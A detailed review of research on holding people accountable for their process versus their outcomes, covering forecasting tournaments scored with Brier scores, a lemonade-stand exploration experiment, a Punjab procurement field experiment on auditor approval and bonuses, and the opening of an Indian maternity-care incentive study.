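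Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. When they divided the tasks by complexity, performance was 0.96 standard deviations higher under process accountability on simple tasks and 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability on complex tasks.

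These two averages seem to confirm and extend De Langhe's result, but they are not reliable enough to guide anyone's choice. Results varied enormously within each category. The reviewers classed the phone task as complex, although process accountability had its advantage on the additive version. They also counted the ten-month forecasting tournament as a laboratory experiment. Their table of samples gives identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, and for another it lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability. It is still plausible that the better form of accountability depends on the task.

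### Following a rule too closely or not closely enough

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors people can make with a recommended method. Excessive conformity is following the method when it doesn't work, and excessive deviation is abandoning it when it does. In a task where participants learned to make predictions from several imperfect clues, process accountability led to more conformity errors and outcome accountability led to more deviation errors.

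An older experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), which De Langhe describes, illustrates the second kind of error. Participants saw a student's grades in three courses and judged whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them they would be right 70 percent of the time if they answered "honours" whenever at least two of the grades were As. Participants who were paid and evaluated for accuracy departed from this rule more often than a control group and did worse.

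Someone who always follows the rule is right in 70 percent of cases, while someone who follows it four times out of five and otherwise gives the opposite answer, without being able to tell which cases are exceptions, is right in only 62 percent ($0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3$). Because the rule is wrong three times in ten, people see plenty of apparent reasons to abandon it, and pressure to be accurate makes them more tempted to act on those reasons.

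With a bad rule, the same willingness to deviate would help. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how effective the prescribed rule is and how much of the uncertainty is irreducible. In two further studies, group norms focused on the self reduced excess conformity under process accountability, and norms focused on others reduced excess deviation under outcome accountability.

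These results suggest a reason to hold people accountable for both their method and their outcomes. People who have to defend their method might be reluctant to abandon a good rule on a whim, and having to defend their outcomes as well might make them reluctant to keep following a bad one. Only experiments in which the same person is accountable for both can settle whether people respond this way.

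### Answering for strategy and profit together

There are also reasons to expect the combination to fail. Patil and colleagues draw on research about teams whose members earn both individual and group rewards. Members often respond to the conflict by concentrating on one goal and neglecting the other, which lowers performance. Competing goals can also leave people unable to decide.

*What I do or how I do it* (2021) makes the opposite prediction. It argues that defending a result and defending a method require answering two different questions, which slows people down and makes them less likely to fall back on a familiar solution. The researchers therefore expected process accountability to increase exploration (trying new ways of working), especially when people also had to answer for results. They expected outcome accountability to push people toward exploitation (continuing with and refining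 what already works).

One experiment crossed accountability for process with accountability for outcome. Business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds and were asked to make as much profit as they could. In each round they chose a location, a price, a colour and a recipe, and then saw their profit. A letter from the previous manager described settings that earned about 90 units of a fictional currency. He had experimented with everything except the location.

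The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. Students in the first group expected to justify only their total profit to a researcher in another room, those in the second only their strategy, those in the third both, and those in the fourth neither. A round counted as exploration if the student moved to a new location or substantially changed the product at a location other than the original one. Adjusting the recipe at the original location did not count, since the manager had already tried that.

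Students who had to justify their strategy explored in more rounds. The effect was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in exploration that the other factors left unexplained. It also appeared to depend on whether students had to answer for profit. Having to justify a strategy significantly increased exploration among students who also answered for profit, but made no detectable difference among those who did not. However, the difference between these two effects narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance ($p=0.07$).

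A second analysis, of when students stopped exploring for good, showed no sign that the demands reinforced each other. In any given round, students who answered for profit were 1.48 times as likely to stop as those who did not. For students who answered for strategy, the ratio was 0.61. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.90, so on this analysis a student facing both demands would stop exploring at nearly the same rate as a student facing neither.

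Excluding some students from the analysis adds some doubt. The researchers dropped 16 of the 227 students because their answers to a later question suggested that they had misunderstood which kind of accountability they were under. Fifteen of the 16 were supposed to answer for outcomes but felt more accountable for their process. If such students also tended to explore more, removing them would widen the gap between answering for profit alone and answering for both, the comparison that most favours the combination.

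Even without that problem, the comparison would not establish that hybrid accountability is best. Adding a question about strategy increased exploration among students who already had to answer for profit, but this does not show that adding a question about profit improves on process accountability alone. The comparison also measured how much the students explored rather than how much they earned, and students can explore too much.

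The same researchers ran two surveys of employees, with conflicting results. Among 361 employees, those who felt more accountable for their process reported more exploration relative to exploitation, and this relationship was strongest among those who also felt highly accountable for outcomes. Among 438 employees in Britain in 2020, process accountability was again associated with more exploration, but the level of outcome accountability made no difference to the relationship. The second survey measured exploration and exploitation separately and took place during the pandemic. Either of these might explain the discrepancy, as might chance.

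The three studies give fairly consistent evidence that people explore more when asked about their methods. The evidence that combining process and outcome accountability has a benefit of its own is much weaker. The experiment offers some reason for an organization that already judges people by results to ask about methods as well, but no similar reason to start judging results where people already answer for their methods.

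### Short tasks with known answers

The main economic argument for process evaluation is that results are noisy, but the phone experiments kept noise low. In the first two, the features accounted for about four fifths of the variation in popularity, and students saw the correct score after every prediction. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy over 120 rounds would have had a good idea of how well each student judged. In many jobs, a person makes a few important decisions a year, and luck strongly affects each one. Process accountability might have a bigger advantage there than in the laboratory.

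A single session also gives people little time to benefit from exploration, which usually worsens results at first and improves them later. In the lemonade experiment, 63 students were still exploring in the last round, so the game ended before they had settled on a strategy. If pressure for results eventually leads people to better methods, outcome accountability could look harmful over 20 rounds but help over a year.

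The researchers also knew the correct answers, because they had written the formulas that produced them, so they could work out in advance which strategy would succeed. A manager who evaluates a new product or a scientific project often can't, and may have nothing to compare an employee's method with except standard practice. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, notes that there is little research on how accountability affects creative problem solving. He extended the comparison of process and outcome accountability to problems that require sudden insight, where a person may be unable to explain the method even after finding the solution.

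Longer studies can address some of these gaps. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in the ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. They found that outcome accountability, which had looked harmful in shorter experiments, had long-term benefits.

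## The ten-month forecasting tournament

Intelligence analysts estimate the chances of wars, coups and weapons tests. Unlike in the laboratory tasks, nobody can tell them the correct method in advance, and luck affects every result. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argued that American agencies relied heavily on an untested theory that analysts who follow good procedure will make accurate forecasts. Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, later tested a version of this theory on volunteers who forecast world events for ten months.

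### The agencies' bet on procedure

The official standards for analysts, issued in 2007, required them to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically. Accuracy was the last of the eight standards, with a caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish. According to the National Research Council's *Part IV* (2011), analysts were often held more accountable for following procedures than for being right.

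Tetlock and Mellers set out the arguments for this approach in their chapter on accountability systems. They warn that judging analysts by results can reward luck, and that analysts whose careers depend on results may repeat the consensus or insist that a failed forecast was wrong only about the timing. Accuracy is also hard to score, because a warning can lead a government to prevent the predicted event. Someone who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the date but still much closer than most experts. Managers could also raise their analysts' accuracy scores by giving them easier questions.

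Analysts who are judged on their procedure can spend their effort on looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers add that a record of accuracy protects dissenters. Colleagues can dismiss an unpopular view as the product of bad procedure, but this gets harder once the dissenter has been right several times.

Politicians and the public, meanwhile, judged the agencies on results, blaming them first for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. These are opposite errors, and an agency can reduce either one by changing how readily it issues warnings. For example, an agency might detect 69 of every 100 governments that are about to fall and raise false alarms about 31 of every 100 stable ones. If criticism for a miss leads it to warn on weaker evidence, it might then detect 84 of the failing governments but raise false alarms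 about 50 of the stable ones. (These figures assume that the evidence for each kind of government follows a bell curve, with the two averages one standard deviation apart.) The agency would be no better at telling the two kinds apart, and the next critics would complain about false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle accountability ping-pong.

They proposed that analysts give numerical probabilities so that the agencies could check whether the analysts rated best for procedure were also the most accurate. They thought these might be different people, for example because managers gave high ratings to analysts they agreed with. At the time, most intelligence estimates couldn't be scored because they used words such as "might" and "quite possible", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

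### The forecasters and their training

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting competition between five research teams. Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in the competition's fourth year, from 22 August 2014 to 10 June 2015. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in a European Union country before June 2015. They gave a probability for each question, could add a written justification, and could update their forecast until the question closed.

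The participants were an unusual group. Almost all had a university degree, more than half had a postgraduate one, 78 percent were men, and 39 percent had taken part the year before. About a third worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13 that shared forecasts and arguments. Teamwork improved accuracy but did not detectably change the effects of accountability, so the researchers analysed solo and team forecasters together.

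Everyone first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, to revise forecasts as news arrived and time passed, to review past mistakes and to study the rules of the institutions involved. The researchers call the course's guidelines CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its ten topics.

The researchers then told participants for the first time how they would be judged, which depended on random assignment. The outcome group (619 people) heard that only accuracy mattered and that they could use any method. The process group (609) heard that their score would depend on the quality of their forecasting process and that bad luck on a question would not lower it. The hybrid group (622) heard that process and accuracy would count equally. All three groups had taken the same course, so they differed in what they were judged on and in the feedback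 they later received, but not in their prior forecasting training.

A control group with no accountability answered the same questions on a separate platform. Its members had joined after reading press coverage of earlier tournaments and had met fewer entry requirements. They received no training and no feedback.

### Scoring a probability

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and what happened:

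$$B=\sum_k (p_k-o_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave to option $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that option occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 75 percent and it happens, her score is $(1-0.75)^2+(0-0.25)^2=0.125$. If it doesn't happen, her score is 1.125. Someone who says 50 percent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

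The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If she reports a probability $q$, she expects a score of

$$0.7\times 2(1-q)^2+0.3\times 2q^2$$

A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely has an expected Brier score of 0.42 if she reports 70 percent, 0.50 if she reports 50 percent and 0.60 if she reports 100 percent. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is always lowest when she reports her true belief, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

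The researchers scored each forecast on every day it stood and averaged the daily scores. A forecaster who said 50 percent for the first 20 days of a question and 90 percent for the last 10, and turned out to be right, would score $(20\times0.5+10\times0.02)/30=0.34$. Noticing new evidence early therefore improved a forecaster's score.

The researchers also averaged the probabilities within each group and scored the average as if it were one person's forecast. The average usually scores better than the typical member. If two people say 60 and 90 percent and the event happens, they score 0.32 and 0.02, or 0.17 on average, while their average forecast of 75 percent scores 0.125. The difference of 0.045 measures how much they disagreed. If the members of two groups are equally accurate, the group with more disagreement will have the better average forecast.

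### Scoring the process

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from behaviour that the forecasting website could record. The researchers searched the data from the first three years for behaviours that had gone with accuracy, using a statistical method that discards weak predictors. They chose four:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links they included in each justification
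- how often they clicked on news stories on the site
- how many of their comments they marked as "key", meaning especially useful

The four measures counted equally. The researchers took logarithms first, so going from two forecasts per question to four raised the score about as much as going from four to eight. For people in teams, the researchers added other measures, such as how many up-votes a person gave to teammates' comments.

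The other half came from ratings by forecasters in a different part of the tournament, who had taken the same training and were not competing with the writers. They read the key comments without seeing who wrote them or what probability the writer had given. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 for how useful it was to their own forecasting and how well it applied the training. Each comment had about 11 raters on average, and the researchers corrected for raters who were generally harsh or lenient.

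Rewarding people for behaviours that once predicted accuracy is risky. In earlier years, careful forecasters may have clicked on more news stories because they were careful, but clicking more does not make a careless forecaster careful. The researchers told participants the general approach but not which behaviours counted or how the formula combined them. This made the score harder to inflate, but people who wanted to improve had to guess what to change.

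### Accuracy under each kind of accountability

The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast across 135 questions. The last column gives the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to earn the same score.

| Group | Brier score of average forecast | Equivalent probability on the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
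| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Control, no accountability | 0.411 | 55% |

The outcome and hybrid groups both did significantly better than the process group, by 0.23 and 0.15 standard deviations. These differences are small, but an agency that makes thousands of forecasts might value them.

The control group scored much worse, but we can't tell from its score how much accountability helped. Chang and colleagues compare it with an outcome-accountable group that used the same separate platform and scored 0.282. They say people were randomly assigned to these two groups, but they also warn that the people were not well matched and that assignment to the control condition was not random. The control group also received no feedback, so it had less to learn from. Lack of training is a less likely explanation, because another outcome-accountable group without training scored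 0.269, not significantly different from the trained group. The researchers infer that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did, but they used the control group as the baseline for that calculation.

The comparison between the three randomly assigned groups is much stronger. The researchers expected process accountability to help at first, by keeping newcomers to proven methods, and to become a handicap later, when people needed to adapt. Only the second prediction held. On questions from early in the season, individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate. The outcome group then moved ahead, and its estimated advantage grew by 0.041 on the Brier score over the season. Its average forecast also increased its lead over the process group's, both from early questions to late ones and between the opening and closing of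 a single question. Most of these changes would not have appeared in an hour-long laboratory session.

When submitting a forecast, participants could report which of the ten training topics they had used. According to the study's *Appendix*, people who reported using more topics were more accurate, and this was equally true in all three groups. Following the guidelines therefore does not explain why process-accountable forecasters were less accurate. But each extra topic was associated with an improvement of only 0.04 on a standardized version of the Brier score, while process accountability was associated with a loss of about 0.10. Even if using the topics caused the improvement, a process-accountable forecaster would have had to use two or three more per forecast to make up the difference, when the average was 1.6.

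Chang and colleagues suggest that people held accountable for outcomes learn sooner which methods work, while people held accountable for their process can defend their failures and so have less reason to look for better methods. This explanation fits the timing of the results, but the study did not measure how much either group experimented.

### Did the hybrid group match the outcome group?

Chang and colleagues conclude that hybrid accountability performed as well as outcome accountability throughout. This is true of individuals, whose accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions on either of the study's measures. The gap also did not grow during the season.

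The groups' average forecasts did diverge, however. On the Brier score, the outcome group gained about 0.03 on the hybrid group between the opening and closing of a typical question, but its lead was no larger on late questions than on early ones. On absolute error, which adds up the size of each miss without squaring it, the outcome group's lead grew both between a question's opening and closing and from early questions to late ones.

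Absolute error is a poor measure for this purpose because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance of happening expects an absolute error of 0.84 if she reports that belief and 0.60 if she says the event is certain. The outcome group's growing lead on this measure might therefore reflect bolder forecasts as well as better ones. Boldness alone would not explain the group's gain on the Brier score. Both results are also less statistically certain than they appear, because the analysis used daily scores and a group's average forecast changes little from one day to the next.

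Individuals were equally accurate under both schemes but their averaged forecasts were not, possibly because members of the hybrid group disagreed less. People who expect others to rate their reasoning against the same guidelines may come to think alike, and then their errors no longer cancel out. The researchers did not test this. Another possible explanation is that their analysis of individuals used a single score per person per question, so it could not detect gains that came late in the period when a question was open. On this evidence, the two schemes are roughly equal for an organization that relies on each person's own judgment, but one that pools many people's forecasts should expect slightly less accuracy from the hybrid.

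### Who changed readers' minds

Forecasts are more useful to an organization if other people can learn from the reasoning behind them. The raters made their own forecasts, and after reading a comment they could change their probability and say which comment had persuaded them.

The *Appendix* works through a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria. One forecaster gave it a 15 percent chance, citing in a comment the number of aircraft required, the cost and the lack of a United Nations mandate. A reader who had said 30 percent rated the comment 4 for usefulness and lowered their forecast to 15 percent. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the revision improved the reader's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

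Comments from the process group led to an update 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. The process and hybrid rates were both significantly higher than the outcome rate. When readers did update, they became more accurate 85 percent of the time. Process accountability therefore produced helpful comments more often, but the average improvement from an update was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to.

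The raters gave 105,216 ratings to 9,812 comments, and comments from the process and hybrid groups scored higher for usefulness. Length may be part of the reason. The kind of accountability no longer made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of training topics the writer reported using. Raters could see a comment's length but not the writer's list of topics, so a process score that depends on such ratings may partly reward people for writing more. The ratings still contained some real information, since more accurate forecasters tended to receive higher ones.

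The hybrid group's average forecast closed 62 percent of the gap in accuracy between the process and outcome groups, and its comments closed 71 percent of the gap in persuasion between the outcome and process groups. Both figures would be 50 percent if the effects of a half-and-half scheme were halfway between those of its parts. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the hybrid did better than halfway, but there is no sign of the interference between the two demands that some research on competing goals had predicted.

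### Objections and replies

The experiment tested one version of each kind of accountability. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that critics could blame the losing version's design, such as vague guidelines or slow feedback. They reply that three years of data supported the behaviours the process score rewarded, that earlier experiments had found that the training improved accuracy, and that few organizations ever test their own procedures so thoroughly. This defence is reasonable, but their own results weaken it. In the fourth year, training made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the outcome group's average forecast. If learning the guidelines added so little, there was little to gain from rewarding people for applying them.

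The groups also received unequal feedback. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of its questions closed, about three times a month, while the process group received its scores monthly. For the first three months, process forecasters saw examples of good comments instead of ratings of their own. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, so its advantage over the process group could come from better information as well as from different incentives. Chang and colleagues accept that more detailed feedback might have improved the process group's accuracy.

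The sample feedback letter in the *Appendix* tells process-accountable forecasters, apparently by mistake, that the researchers will judge them on their forecasts' accuracy, and then explains the process score. If participants received this version, some may have misunderstood which group they were in.

All participants could see how their questions turned out. Process forecasters did not receive a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended, but they knew when they had been wrong and could learn from it. This probably made the process group more like the hybrid group. If so, the experiment understates the difference between pure process and pure outcome accountability. In an agency that never checks its forecasts, analysts may not even find out when they were wrong.

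More people also dropped out under process accountability. Among those working alone, 86 percent of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 82 percent of the hybrid group and 78 percent of the process group. These uneven dropout rates could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on who left.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers measured success by accuracy, which is also what they rewarded in the outcome group. The experiment therefore compares rewarding people for reaching the goal with rewarding them for behaviour meant to lead to it. Outcome accountability has an advantage when the goal is easy to measure, as it was in the tournament. Every question had a deadline and a clear answer, and participants could practise on more than 130 of them. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results would hold with fewer chances to learn from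 feedback, and an analyst who spends years on one country's nuclear programme may have very few.

The hybrid scheme also weighted process and outcome 50/50 all season, so the researchers had no data on what other weights would do. Some developers use the same split when they blend rewards in model training. The researchers describe the even split as an agnostic choice and think the weight should depend on the task, the people and how reliably good process leads to good results.

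### Rewarding explanations that make readers more accurate

The process score in 2014 and 2015 rewarded comments that readers rated as useful. A later design rewards comments only if they make readers more accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call it a hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament. They define the persuasiveness of an explanation as the average improvement in its readers' scores, which with $N$ readings is

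$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[(p_n-y_n)^2-(p_n+\Delta_n-y_n)^2\Big]$$

where $p_n$ is a reader's probability before reading, $\Delta_n$ is the change afterwards, and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The reader who moved from 30 to 15 percent on the Syrian no-fly zone would add $0.09-0.0225=0.0675$ to the writer's total before averaging. If the comment had moved her to 45 percent instead, it would have cost the writer 0.1125. A long comment that impresses readers without improving their forecasts earns nothing.

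This makes the process score depend on outcomes, which is a problem when the outcomes are decades away. Karger and colleagues wanted to study long-term threats to human survival, and nobody can yet calculate whether a reader's forecast for the year 2100 has improved. For such questions they propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other team's median forecast. Teams can then receive a score within days. But if both teams share a misconception, they can score well and still be wrong, so Karger and colleagues recommend trusting the method only where it also predicts events that can be checked.

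The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of this kind from June to October 2022. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. Some were specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Institute tested bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

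According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

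Several participants offered explanations in comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. He also found most people's notes hastily written. Another doubted that written comments, posted at different times, were good enough for discussing such complex subjects. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. In the 2014–15 tournament, by contrast, readers considered narrow questions that would close within months, and many had no prior opinion to defend.

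The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the shorter-term questions that closed by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Neither group therefore had a general reason to defer to the other based on its record.

Both groups underestimated progress in artificial intelligence, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups had assigned to the results that language models achieved on three tests.

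| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A writer who persuaded a superforecaster to raise her forecast on the mathematics test from 9.3 to 21.4 percent would have earned about 0.20 under Karger and colleagues' formula, three times as much as in the Syrian example. The experts may well have had explanations of that value, but rewarding persuasion did not bring the two groups together on the larger questions.

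The rewards may still have helped, since participants might have shared even less without the bonuses. The 2022 tournament couldn't test this because it offered everyone the same combination of incentives, with no group rewarded for accuracy alone. The 2014–15 experiment is still the better evidence on combined evaluation because it randomly assigned people to different schemes. No experiment has yet randomly assigned people to be scored on how much their explanations improve other people's forecasts.

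## Field experiments on rules, approvals and pay for results

The forecasters in the tournament could submit any probability, and the organizers scored their process afterwards. Many employees have less freedom because someone must approve their procedure first. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) studied such an approval requirement in the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, where an auditor had to approve the paperwork for a purchase before the seller was paid. In a randomized experiment, the government loosened this requirement for some of its buyers, paid others for getting low prices, and did both for a third group.

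### An auditor who can withhold payment

Each government office in Punjab has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. When a teacher asks for pens, for example, the officer usually collects three quotes, chooses the cheapest, takes delivery and sends the documents to the district branch of the Accountant General, a federal agency. Once an auditor there accepts the documents, the officer receives a cheque for the seller. The auditor can ask for more documents first, which delays the payment.

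The officers already felt more accountable for process than for outcome. The government's stated aim was value for money, but officers were much more likely to say that incomplete paperwork would severely damage their careers than that overpaying would.

In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices in 26 districts to four groups. Of these, 587, with about 600 officers, took part. The control group carried on as before. In the bonus group, a committee ranked officers twice a year on value for money against others in the same district and department. The top 7.5 percent earned two months' extra salary, the next 22.5 percent one month's, the next 45 percent half a month's, and the rest nothing.

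Officers in the autonomy group could spend 100,000 rupees in cash (about $1,000, or a tenth of an average budget) without prior approval. For their other purchases, the finance department gave officers and auditors a checklist of the documents an auditor could require. Auditors could still examine the cash purchases after the end of the year, so the treatment reduced and clarified the checks on officers without removing them. The fourth group received both the bonuses and the autonomy.

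In this report's terms, the bonus group combined a procedure-first gate with a reward for outcomes. The group with both changes came closest to pure outcome accountability.

### Finding the price of the same pen

Low prices are a good result only if the goods are of equal quality. The researchers therefore concentrated on 25 standard products, such as paper, soap and light bulbs, and had officers record each item's features in an online system. Staff visited offices at random to check the entries and found no misreporting. After dropping the highest and lowest 1 percent of prices, most of which came from typing errors, they had 21,183 purchases over two years.

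They then used the control group's purchases to estimate how much each feature added to a product's price. The sum of these amounts is the price a control office would be expected to pay for the same item. Actual prices varied widely. For a pen with an expected price of 25 rupees, one office paid 3.50 and another paid 115.

The bonuses began in the first year and the autonomy in the second, so the main comparison uses the 11,771 purchases from the second year. The table shows the estimated change in price relative to the control group, adjusted for the items' features and quantities.

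| | Ordinary approval | Looser approval |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 (control) | −8.6% |
| Bonus for low prices | −2.6% | −8.3% |

Autonomy cut prices by about 9 percent, with or without the bonus. The bonus alone cut them by about 3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was also uncertain ($p=0.08$), so the evidence that autonomy cut prices is stronger than the evidence that it cut them more than the bonus did.

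Officers did not achieve the lower prices by buying less. Neither autonomy nor the bonus alone changed the kinds of goods they bought. Among officers given both, one of three measures suggested a shift toward more expensive varieties, but the price comparison accounts for that.

The savings from autonomy in about 150 offices would pay for five schools. The bonus saved an estimated 45 percent more than it cost, but the estimate is so imprecise that the government may have lost money.

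### Prompt auditors and slow ones

Bandiera and colleagues think the average effect of the bonus was small because many officers had little control over prices. To test this, they classified auditors by the share of approvals they left until June, the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets lapse. An auditor with a high share might be inefficient, or might be holding up payments until officers offer something in return.

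According to the paper's introduction, the bonus cut prices by 6 percent where auditors approved promptly and had no effect where they left more than 48 percent of approvals until June. Autonomy had no effect under prompt auditors and cut prices by up to 20 percent under slow ones. These sizes are uncertain, since the paper gives different figures elsewhere. When districts are divided at the 48 percent mark, the bonus's estimated effect under the prompter auditors is about 11 percent, and the conclusion gives the largest effect of autonomy as 15 percent.

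Officers' use of time followed the same pattern. In a survey at the end of the experiment, officers with the bonus reported spending about 8 percentage points more of their time on procurement than the control group if their auditor was prompt, but no more if the auditor was slow. Officers with autonomy reported spending about 7 points more under slow auditors. They also spent less time negotiating with the auditor's office and cared less whether a seller offered credit or could help get bills passed, which probably left them freer to choose sellers on price.

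Autonomy also reduced the longest waits for approval, but only under slow auditors. Sellers who expect to wait for their money may charge more, so faster payment could explain some of the savings. It can't explain all of them. An average officer had a budget of a million rupees and saved about 85,000, but could pay only 100,000 in cash. If the whole saving came from avoiding six-month waits on those cash purchases, the annual interest rate $r$ that sellers built into their prices would have to satisfy

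$$100{,}000\,\big[(1+r)^{1/2}-1\big]=85{,}000$$

which gives a rate of 242 percent, far above market rates.

The evidence on auditors is weaker than the evidence on average effects. The researchers did not randomly assign auditors to districts, so slow auditors may work in districts that differ in other ways. They had not planned this comparison before the experiment. They also set the cutoffs between good and bad auditors where the difference in effects became statistically significant, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

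However, the pattern also appears in an analysis without dividing lines, and it remains when the researchers account for officers who submit their bills late. A different measure of auditors, based on officers' complaints about delays and unclear requirements, gives similar results, particularly for autonomy.

### When a bonus can't change the result

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which officers and auditors can each be good or bad. A bad officer is corrupt or careless and pays too much. A bad auditor raises prices by demanding bribes or delaying payment, while a good one restrains a bad officer. In the model, autonomy removes the auditor and the bonus makes a bad officer behave like a good one. The table shows their example prices, where 100 is the lowest price at which anyone will sell.

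| Officer and auditor | No change | Bonus | Autonomy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer, good auditor | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad officer, good auditor | 113 | 100 | 123 | 100 |
| Good officer, bad auditor | 135 | 135 | 100 | 100 |
| Bad officer, bad auditor | 138 | 135 | 123 | 100 |

Under a good auditor, the bonus lowers the bad officer's price from 113 to 100. Under a bad auditor, it lowers the price only from 138 to 135, because the auditor takes most of the gain. For instance, if the officer stops asking sellers for a bribe, the auditor can ask for a bigger bribe.

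Autonomy helps when the auditor is bad, whether the officer is good or bad, but does harm when a good auditor was restraining a bad officer. If half the officers are bad, these prices imply that autonomy lowers the average price as long as more than one auditor in six is bad. So requiring an auditor's approval can do harm even if auditors are generally more honest than the people they check.

The results for the combined group do not fit this model well. If bonuses improve officers' behaviour, they should help most when the auditor can no longer absorb the gains. In the last row of the table, adding the bonus to autonomy lowers the price from 123 to 100. In the experiment, adding the bonus made no detectable difference, although the results do not rule out an extra effect of several percentage points in either direction.

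The real bonus may have been too weak to change officers' behavior as much as it does in the model, since three quarters of them won something. The experiment also loosened the approval rules only partly, so slow auditors may have kept enough power to limit the bonus's effect. The evidence that slow approval blocks incentives comes from comparing districts, and the randomized groups do not show that loosening approval made the bonus work.

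Approval rules may still be worth their cost if they prevent scandals. But the highest prices paid in the autonomy group fell, if anything, which suggests that autonomy did not lead a few officers to pay outrageous prices. Bandiera and colleagues calculate that scandals would have to cost the government more than 10 million rupees to justify the strict rules. However, all four groups had to report their purchases in detail and knew that staff might visit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a government loosened approval without any other scrutiny.

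It also tested two changes together. The cash allowance removed the approval gate for some purchases, while the checklist limited the auditor's discretion over the rest. If the checklist produced most of the effect, an organization could keep the gate but would need to give it fixed criteria.

### Paying for recommended care or for healthy mothers

In Punjab everyone could agree on what a good price was, and officers mainly needed the freedom to look for one. Medical care adds the problem of knowing which methods work. Mohanan and colleagues compared paying private maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, India, for following recommended practice with paying them for health results. No group was paid for both, so the experiment compares process and outcome accountability but does not test combining them.

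Of the 135 providers in the final sample, 38 were paid for practice, 53 were paid for results and 44 were in a control group. All received the same guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Indian government. Both incentive contracts paid a maximum of about 150,000 rupees (roughly $2,700 at the time), or slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist's annual salary.

The contract for practice covered five areas of care. In childbirth care, for example, a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point of adherence to the guidelines above 65 percent. The contract for results covered haemorrhage after birth, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), sepsis and newborn deaths. A provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point the haemorrhage rate was below 35 percent, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died.

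The researchers did not rely on providers' reports of care or outcomes, because providers could have earned more by reporting selectively or sending difficult cases elsewhere. Instead, they interviewed 2,895 mothers one to three weeks after birth, aiming for 25 per provider. They chose questions that earlier studies had validated or whose answers had matched nurses' observations of 150 deliveries. They also surveyed households near each clinic to look for patients whom the provider had left off the list or turned away. Doing so would have cancelled the provider's contract.

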